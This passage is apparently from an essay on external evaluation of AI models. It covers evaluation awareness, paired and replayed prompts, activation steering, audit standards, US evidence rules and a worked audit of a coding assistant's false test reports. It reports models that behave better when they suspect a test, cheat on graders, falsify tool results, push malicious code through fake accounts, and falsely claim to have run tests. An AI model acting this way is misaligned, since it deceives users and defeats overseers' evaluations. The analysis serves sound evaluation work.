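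Vishwarupe and colleagues also define a normalised version, which divides the differential by the typical spread of the scores so that different behaviours can be compared. It works badly for rare behaviour. In the invented example it is about −0.18, which is smaller than what is usually called a small effect, even though false reports are five times as common in the use-like setting. They advise reporting both numbers and treating the raw differential as the main one.

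Building the use-like setting is the hard part. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest asking people to sort unlabelled prompts from the two sets. If people can tell them apart, the evaluator can list the features they noticed and remove these one at a time to see which change the model's behaviour. If people can't, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may respond to differences that people miss. Some tasks, such as competition problems, exist only as tests, and for these the evaluator should report the differential as undetermined.

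The framework has four layers of evidence: the model's behaviour, its own statements that it is in a test, internal signs that it recognises a test, and the effect of individual cues. Vishwarupe and colleagues put behaviour first for two reasons. First, safety claims are about what a model does, and a model may represent its situation as a test internally without acting on it. Second, anyone with an API account and enough money for queries can compare behaviour, whereas an audit built around internal readings would depend on the developer's cooperation.

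Vishwarupe and colleagues applied the framework to published accounts of earlier incidents without running any models themselves, so the paper doesn't show how well the method works in practice. The exercise did expose gaps in what developers publish. For example, the 16% recognition figure for the destructive-coding test came without a matching measurement of behaviour in ordinary use, so they would suspend any claim about deployment until someone made that measurement.

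### Do outsiders need to see inside the model?

Apollo Research argued in the same month that outside evaluators need white-box access, mainly because a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that describes activations in words, it found unstated awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5% and stated awareness at 0.8%. An evaluator who sees only text would miss most of this, and so could not tell whether a model that behaved well in a test would also do so when it didn't suspect one.

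*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of Apollo's preliminary tests of Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on the same model and named evaluation awareness as its primary concern with the alignment assessment.

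Apollo Research asks for, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to train the model further. It also asks that if a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested in its own tests, outside evaluators get an equivalent tool. By September, Apollo was asking for access equivalent to an employee's, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

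Apollo overstates the problem when it says evaluators must assume that a model's awareness of being tested always materially affects black-box results. Fable 5.1's cheating rate hardly changed when the prompt announced a test. Apollo's o3 experiment also required editing the model's written reasoning, which takes more than black-box access but less than access to activations.

Its argument does identify a serious weakness in the behavioural method, which works only if the model takes at least some of the use-like prompts for real. In another invented case, the assistant falsely reports testing in 0.5% of runs when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 96% of the test-like runs and, because the imitation is poor, in 90% of the use-like ones. The expected rates of false reports are 0.68% and 0.95%. With 500 runs of each kind, the evaluator would probably find no clear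 difference and conclude that the assistant behaves consistently. But if the assistant almost never suspects a test when working for real customers, its rate there would be close to 5%.

A large difference in behaviour between test-like and use-like prompts is good evidence that a model behaves differently under test, even without internal readings. A difference near zero is much weaker evidence that it behaves the same, because the model may have recognised the use-like prompts as tests too. Internal readings could help show whether it did.

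White-box access does not by itself show how much a model's behaviour changes under test. Anthropic has full access to its own models. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts got a high score for evaluation awareness, meaning an AI judge assessed that the internal readings connected the model's awareness to a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's safety report gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the resulting change in behaviour. The 43% figure is based on a judge's interpretation of readings, and an evaluator could not use it to correct a measured rate of deception.

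An experiment could help to decide between the two positions. Researchers could train several open models to misbehave at known rates in real use and at lower rates when they detect a test. Some models would detect only crude clues, and others subtle ones. One team would have only API access and would compare behaviour in the two settings. A second team would have the weights and could suppress the models' awareness of being tested. Each team would then estimate the rate of misbehaviour in real use. If the first team's estimates were about as accurate as the second's, outsiders would have little need for white-box access for this purpose. If the first team found no difference in models where the second team did, Apollo would be right. For a closed model, the developer could compare both estimates with the rate its monitors find among customers, after correcting for the monitors' errors.

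Such a comparison would also help with a current dispute. After the July incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree on whether the models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

### More realistic tests

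The simplest remedy is to remove signs that the model is being tested, such as invented company names, unusually tidy folders and obvious temptations to cheat. An outsider can do this alone with any model sold to the public, though the test will be more realistic if the developer shares the system prompts and tools that customers' agents use.

How often a model cheats seems to depend on the kind of temptation a test offers. Peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of honeypots, tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, and hardly ever on most of the tasks. But it cheated on a programming task from another benchmark, whose flaws nobody had planted as bait. Peralice's impression was that outside recognisable honeypots, Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A single task is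 weak evidence for that, but an evaluator who used only honeypots would have had no reason to check how the model behaves on other tasks.

A realistic setting doesn't guarantee that the model will treat it as real, as the attacks by Mythos 5 showed. That test also shows the danger of making a setting too realistic. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice for cybersecurity tests. It has since ended that practice.

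### Paired prompts

An outsider working alone can also compare test-like and use-like prompts, as peralice did. This takes little work when the two versions differ by one sentence, but a line about a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour" might both reveal the test and act as a hint to behave well, in which case the model would be following an instruction. An evaluator could check this with a second line of the same length about a benchmark that measures speed. If cheating fell just as much with that line, recognition of a test would be the better explanation.

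The version without the line is also not a sample of ordinary use, because Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of those runs. If suspicion reduces its cheating, the rate without any suspicion would be higher than 34%, and comparing the two versions would underestimate the effect of suspicion.

### Replaying real usage

Evaluators can have the new model write the next turn of real conversations instead of inventing a setting that resembles ordinary use. OpenAI did this to forecast how GPT-6 Astra would behave inside the company. Anthropic's autoencoder readings suggest that models rarely treat real conversations as tests.

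The last turn is still artificial. Astra's tools were simulated, so a model could notice that an expected file is missing. A different model may have written the earlier replies, and old conversations can't include newly invented uses. Replay also takes a lot of computing. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect most audits to replay only a sample, and want the report to state what fraction of the original test the replay covers. The results apply only to the version of the model that the evaluator ran.

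For most claims, an outsider can't do this alone, because the developer holds the conversations and owes its users privacy. A company that uses the coding assistant could replay its own past jobs, and researchers could ask volunteers to donate theirs, but neither group is likely to be typical of all customers. An embedded evaluator could instead choose the sampling rule and grading code and run the replay on the developer's servers, so the conversations never leave the company.

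### Weakening the internal signal

An evaluator with white-box access can steer the model to reduce its internal representation of being tested. The evaluator computes the pattern to suppress by subtracting the model's average activations on ordinary conversation from its average activations on prompts that look like tests. The evaluator then reruns the safety test with this pattern suppressed and compares the rate of bad behaviour with the rate in the unmodified model.

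Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6. According to a passage Ivanov quotes, suppressing a pattern called "Testing vs. Conversation" made the model mention being tested less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. Apollo reports that Anthropic did the same with Mythos Preview and also found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

The increase is hard to interpret. Prompts from tests and conversations differ in subject and format as well as in purpose, so the pattern may also carry information that helps the model to be careful. Suppressing it could make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to awareness, so the evaluator again needs a random pattern for comparison. Steering may also fail to remove the awareness. The model may mention testing less but still recognise tests, since much of that recognition was never put into words, and it may still behave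 better than it would with customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

An outsider can do all this alone with open weights. With a closed model, the developer has to run the steering or offer an interface that lets evaluators switch it on, which is what Apollo's demand for parity would require. The interface need not reveal any activations, but without them the evaluator would have to trust that the switch does what the developer claims. The evaluator could check this by giving the model a sorting task like the one Needham and colleagues used, with the switch off and then on. If the steering works, the model's score should fall towards 0.5, while its scores on unrelated tasks stay about the same.

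## Deciding whether the evidence meets a standard

No single rule determines when evidence about a model's behaviour is good enough. A regulator, a judge and a company choosing a coding assistant could reasonably treat the same 500 transcripts differently. The regulator wants to know whether the developer followed a code it signed, the judge has to decide whether a jury should hear the evidence, and the company mostly wants to know how often the assistant will misreport its work. Several bodies have written down what they expect of an evaluation, but most of these documents cover only part of what an evaluator of the 3-in-500 claim would need.

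### What the main standards ask for

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which builds on US government guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is the most practical. Besides full logs, it calls for a label on every run that gives its purpose, such as debugging, development or final test. If the coding assistant's developer had labelled its four batches in advance, it could not have waited to see the counts, then published the lowest and called the other three batches practice runs. The guide also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators write down and agree their plan before they collect data.

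The guide also recommends keeping the tasks used to adjust a test separate from those used for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests 70–80% of the tasks for adjustment and 20–30% for the final test. This prevents evaluators from tuning the test until it gives a particular answer, but it leaves fewer tasks for detecting rare behaviour. With 100 of the 500 coding tasks left for the final test, a model that deceives users 0.6% of the time would show no deception in 55% of such tests. The guide does say that the number of tasks matters more than the percentage.

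OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) starts from the type of claim. An evaluation may test what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold up, or how several models compare under the same conditions. The evaluator should explain which of these they tested, which tools and budget the model had, and how they looked for anything that could distort the score.

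The playbook's examples show how large those distortions can be. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some runs, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so a score like that is a lower bound on what the model can do.

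OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding tool. This makes the test more like ordinary use, but a fault in Codex's logging could affect OpenAI's results and the evaluator's in the same way. An evaluator should therefore keep some records that don't pass through Codex.

Neither document settles how to test the claim about the coding assistant. The network's guide doesn't cover such tests or the interpretation of results, which is where the developer's reasoning is weakest. The playbook says in a footnote that it does not try to resolve how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment or propensity.

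#### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade the audit as a whole, using four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) that describe how much confidence a reader can have in the auditor's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system, while at the higher levels they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out any material deception by the company.

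AAL-1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier model developers. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on company statements. In January 2026, they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

These levels are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3, because an evaluator could have very deep access to a model and still provide little assurance. Suppose the coding assistant's developer supplied the weights and activations but chose the auditor, wrote the test and refused to let anyone look for other batches. The auditor could learn a lot about the model but would still have to trust the company's claim that it had disclosed every batch.

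Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with conditions and to lapse when they no longer hold. A verdict on the coding assistant, for example, might lapse when the developer changes its system prompt. Few evaluation reports include such conditions, although models change often enough to make them necessary.

#### The EU code, audit cards and other formats

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have to meet three standards in their model evaluations: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test. External validity means the result also holds outside the test. The 3-in-500 figure might be internally valid but not externally valid if the assistant behaves differently for customers.

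Audit cards, a reporting format that academic researchers proposed in 2025, list who the auditor is, what they examined and how, what access they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. A completed card makes some weaknesses easy to see, such as an auditor who works for a customer of the developer, but it doesn't ensure that the audit is good.

Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent evaluation organisations and a new standard for their work. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to describe which kind of user a test represents, since a typical user, a specialist and a malicious user may see very different behaviour.

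| | Network guide | Playbook | AI Assurance Levels | EU code | Audit cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | For third parties, but sets no test of independence | Sets no test of independence | Disclosed finances, standard contract terms, cooling-off periods between jobs | Qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions | Auditor's identity and conflicts of interest |
| Access | Evaluator notes the provider and whether safeguards were on | Reasoning traces where needed to assess deception | Deep and secure, in proportion to the assurance sought | "Appropriate" | What the auditor could see and use |
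| Reproducibility | Versioned code, repeated trials, stated uncertainty | Tools, settings and budget | Reproducible procedures where feasible | Required | Description of methods |
| Record keeping | Full task and grader logs, labelled by purpose | Evidence of how the result came about | Traceable process, with conditions on each finding | Documentation for the EU's AI Office | Steps that protected the process |
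| Disclosure | Changes to the test and the reasons for them | Claim, system tested and validity checks, subject to confidentiality | Public summary or redacted report; full report to the board | Report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | The completed card |

The documents with the most detailed advice on testing have the least advice on independence. An evaluator could follow every technical instruction in the network's guide, and the developer could still choose which results to publish. For a claimed rate like 3 in 500, it would make sense to use the guide for the test and the proposals by Brundage and colleagues for the contract.

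### How a US court would treat the same records

Federal courts in the United States apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to all expert testimony. Whoever calls an expert must show that four things are more likely true than not: the testimony will help the judge or jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges have also considered whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether other specialists accept it.

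Suppose a customer sues over untested code, and an evaluator testifies for the developer. The evaluator could probably explain how they graded the 500 transcripts and what they counted. If they also told the jury that the assistant rarely deceives customers, the customer's lawyer could object that one batch of artificial tasks is not enough data to support that opinion. Evidence from a lie detector would be hard to defend under the same rule if its error rate on false reports of testing were unknown.

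The standard for authenticity is much lower. A party usually needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is, and a certificate may be enough for computer records. A transcript could therefore reach the jury as an authentic company record even if an agent had falsified a tool result in it. The other side would have to challenge the transcript's reliability.

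#### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI system, but it doesn't clearly apply when someone presents a system's output without an expert. In an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

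A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the Rule 702 tests to the output itself. The first draft, quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments. Because most commentators thought that term was too broad, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) narrowed the rule to AI. It also added that the party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

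The draft's explanatory note covers much of what an evaluator would check. A court would usually consider whether someone had validated the system in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. It would also consider whether evaluators independent of the developer had tested the system, and whether they and the opposing party had access to it. If the draft became law, a model's output might be harder to use in court if its developer had refused outside access.

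Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is unlikely to become law soon. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and to consult technology experts first. The revised version would need a new round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says it could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving slowly toward shelving the project.

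Even if Rule 707 passed, it would cover only output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. That probably includes an AI grader's verdict that a run was deceptive, but probably not the transcript of the run, because a party would offer the transcript to show what the assistant did, just as a security video shows what a person did.

The committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c), in reserve for suspected fakes. A party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely authentic than not. The committee saw no urgent need for the rule, partly because only 15 judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfakes.

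The draft mentions text as well as images and video, so it might apply to transcripts that an agent had altered. A lawyer might challenge a transcript from the Hugging Face attack by pointing out that agents had falsified about 7% of the set. That would probably not be enough, because the committee's note requires evidence about the particular item, such as a server log that contradicts the transcript, and rejects broad claims that anything could be fake.

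#### Obtaining logs through a lawsuit

Courts, unlike evaluators, can also force a developer to hand over records. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. In November, Wang ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

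OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It objected that nearly all the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that handing them over would harm its users' privacy. Wang rejected the proposal, partly because the other conversations could also matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

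The publishers had the better argument if the goal is to measure how often a behaviour occurs. When a developer selects conversations by keyword, evaluators can't calculate a rate without knowing how many conversations the set was drawn from. The first transcripts that METR and Redwood Research received had the same problem. In a random sample of 20 million conversations, a behaviour that occurs once in a million should appear about 20 times. The sample can't include conversations that OpenAI had deleted before the order, though, and a protective order limits who may see the rest. The lawsuit gave the publishers' side much better access than most evaluators get, but the public still can't check the logs.

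### Who may publish the findings

An evaluator may reach a sound conclusion and then need the developer's permission to publish it. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern that the findings could reveal trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and that OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information.

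The companies have real reasons to want to review reports before publication. A report could reveal an unreleased model, a weakness in a safety filter or a customer's data, and the disclosure couldn't be undone. A new evaluator may also make factual mistakes that the developer's staff would quickly catch. Some evaluators accept limits on transparency too. The Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but the UK AI Security Institute says it makes exceptions for material such as test questions on biological weapons and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Publishing the test questions would also spoil the test for later models.

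The argument against giving companies control over a report is that readers can't tell what it would have said otherwise. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. They want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. If a report contains sensitive details, the public could get a redacted version, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator get the full version.

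A company's right to approve a whole report before publication weakens the evidence more than a right to redact parts of it. Suppose a model has a serious fault that each evaluator independently has a 50% chance of finding, and evaluators never report a fault that isn't there. If the company commissions four evaluations and must publish them all, a faulty model would get four clean reports only one time in 16, so four clean reports are good evidence that the model is sound. If the company instead secretly commissions eight and chooses which four to publish, it would have at least four clean reports for the faulty model about 64% of the time. Readers would see the same four clean reports either way, but the reports would be almost worthless as evidence if the company had selected them.

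Redaction is less harmful when the evaluator can describe the terms, as METR could at OpenAI. A reasonable contract would also list in advance the kinds of information the developer may remove, set a deadline for the developer's review, and let the evaluator publish the number of cuts and whether any affected a conclusion. The existence of every commissioned evaluation should be public from the day it starts, so that outsiders can notice if no report appears.

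Even then, a company could call an embarrassing fact a trade secret, and an evaluator could hint at a secret by describing what was removed. A third party, perhaps a government institute with clearance to read the full report, could settle such disputes without publishing the text in question.

### What the White House accord requires

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised in a September 2026 accord with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Standards for the companies' internal controls and reviews by their boards follow in January.

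This is a change from the earlier industry position. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments (2025) described practices that its member companies used "where appropriate", which left each company to decide whether to involve outsiders. However, the accord is still voluntary.

The deadlines don't settle which records an auditor may see, whether an auditor may also be a customer or supplier of the company, who pays for the audit, or whether the results will be public. The companies are also to hire their auditors before the standards for internal controls are due, so an auditor who signs a contract in December may have to negotiate access without knowing what the January standards will require.

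Auditing internal controls is also different from testing a model's behaviour. An auditor might confirm that the coding assistant's developer has a procedure for logging test runs and that staff follow it, without reading any transcripts. This wouldn't show how often the assistant deceives anyone, but it would help evaluators check the 3-in-500 claim, since a company that reliably logs every run will have a record of the other three batches.

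Financial auditing has ways to close some of these gaps. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body will matter more if audits become compulsory. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Compulsory audits could make the independence problem worse if they create a large market in which companies pick the most agreeable auditor.

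### A verdict on 3 in 500

Suppose an evaluator gets unusually good access to the coding assistant and has to reach a verdict. The developer makes three claims:

1. The assistant deceived users in 3 of 500 test runs.
2. It therefore rarely deceives users.
3. The three false reports of testing were honest mistakes.

The developer first offers its summary score, the 500 transcripts with raw reasoning, lie detector readings for the three deceptive runs, and the assistant's answers when staff asked about those runs. The evaluator searches the company's computing records and finds three more batches on the same tasks. The developer hands over their transcripts, which contain 9, 11 and 8 false reports, bringing the total to 31 in 2,000 runs.

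The developer sealed every transcript on the day of the run and committed to the random seeds beforehand, so the evaluator can recompute the text. The evaluator recomputes all 2,000 transcripts, and they match. A random sample of 100 would not be enough, because even if all 100 passed, up to about 3% of the 2,000 could still be invented, and 60 concealed deceptions would nearly triple the count. To check the tool results, the evaluator compares each final message with a log of commands that a separate team kept on a system the assistant could not reach. In the same 31 runs, the assistant reported running a test that isn't in the log.

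Finally, the evaluator presents the 500 tasks as customers' jobs and runs them once, as in the earlier example. The assistant falsely reports testing in 15 of them.

| Record | Authentic? | Complete? | Repeatable? | Does it support the developer's conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary score | Yes, it matches the first batch | No, it omits three batches | Poorly; the other batches had 8 to 11 | Claim 1 only |
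| Transcripts of 2,000 runs | Yes, by recomputation and the command log | Yes, as far as the computing records go | Yes, within sampling error | Confirm claim 1, weaken claim 2 |
| Raw reasoning | Yes, by recomputation | Yes | Yes, from the same seeds | Not enough for claim 3 |
| Lie-detector readings | Yes, recomputed from the weights | No, only 3 of the 31 deceptive runs | Yes | Not without tests on similar lies |
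| Assistant's later answers | Yes, from saved conversations | Unknown; staff may have asked more than once | Varies with the wording | No |
| Customer-style runs | Yes, the evaluator ran them | Yes | Not yet; one batch | Weaken claim 2 |

Claim 1 is true but misleading. The first batch did contain three false reports, but that was the lowest count of the four batches and the only one published. The developer need not have done anything unusual to get such a low count, because differences as large as those among the four batches would arise by chance about one time in five.

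For claim 2, the best estimate from the test runs is 31 in 2,000, or 1.55%. The four runs of each task are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the design effect is 1.9 and the 95% interval is about 1.0% to 2.5%. The estimate for customer-style jobs is 3.0%, with an interval of 1.8% to 4.9%. "Rarely" has no agreed meaning, but both intervals are above 0.6%.

The extra batches also weaken the evidence that the assistant behaves better under test. The 15 false reports in 500 customer-style runs looked like a clear difference when compared with the first batch alone, but the difference from all four batches is only just within what chance could produce. Reporting only the first batch made the assistant look both better overall and more sensitive to being tested than the full evidence supports.

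Claim 3 remains open. In some of the 31 runs, the assistant wrote in its reasoning that the tests had passed earlier, which fits an honest mistake but doesn't prove one. In others it wrote nothing about tests, which fits either explanation. The detector might help if the developer tested it on known false reports of testing and then applied it to all 31 runs. The evaluator could also edit the reasoning and see whether the assistant corrects itself. Until someone does this, the developer should not present the mistakes as honest.

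The strongest conclusion that the evidence allows is therefore something like this:

> This version of the assistant falsely told the user that it had run a test in 31 of 2,000 runs of 500 coding tasks (1.55%, 95% interval about 1.0% to 2.5%). The published figure of 3 in 500 came from the lowest of four batches. The assistant made the same false claim in 15 of 500 runs that imitated customers' jobs (3.0%, interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The evidence does not show whether these false claims were mistakes or lies, and it does not measure other kinds of deception or the rate among real customers.

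The conclusion still depends on the computing records. The developer could have run a fifth batch on machines those records don't cover, and the evaluator can't exclude this. AAL-4 is meant to rule out that kind of deception.

An outsider with only a customer's account could have run the customer-style test and published the result of 15 in 500, provided they could confirm which commands ran. They could not have confirmed the original count of 3, discovered the other batches or checked the detector. Their report would still have given a buyer good reason to doubt the advertised 0.6%.

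The verdict has different consequences for different users. A buyer who can tolerate false reports in at most 1% of jobs should probably choose another assistant or run the tests separately. A regulator could ask why the developer left out three batches. A court could well admit the transcripts and the count but exclude the developer's opinion that the assistant made honest mistakes.
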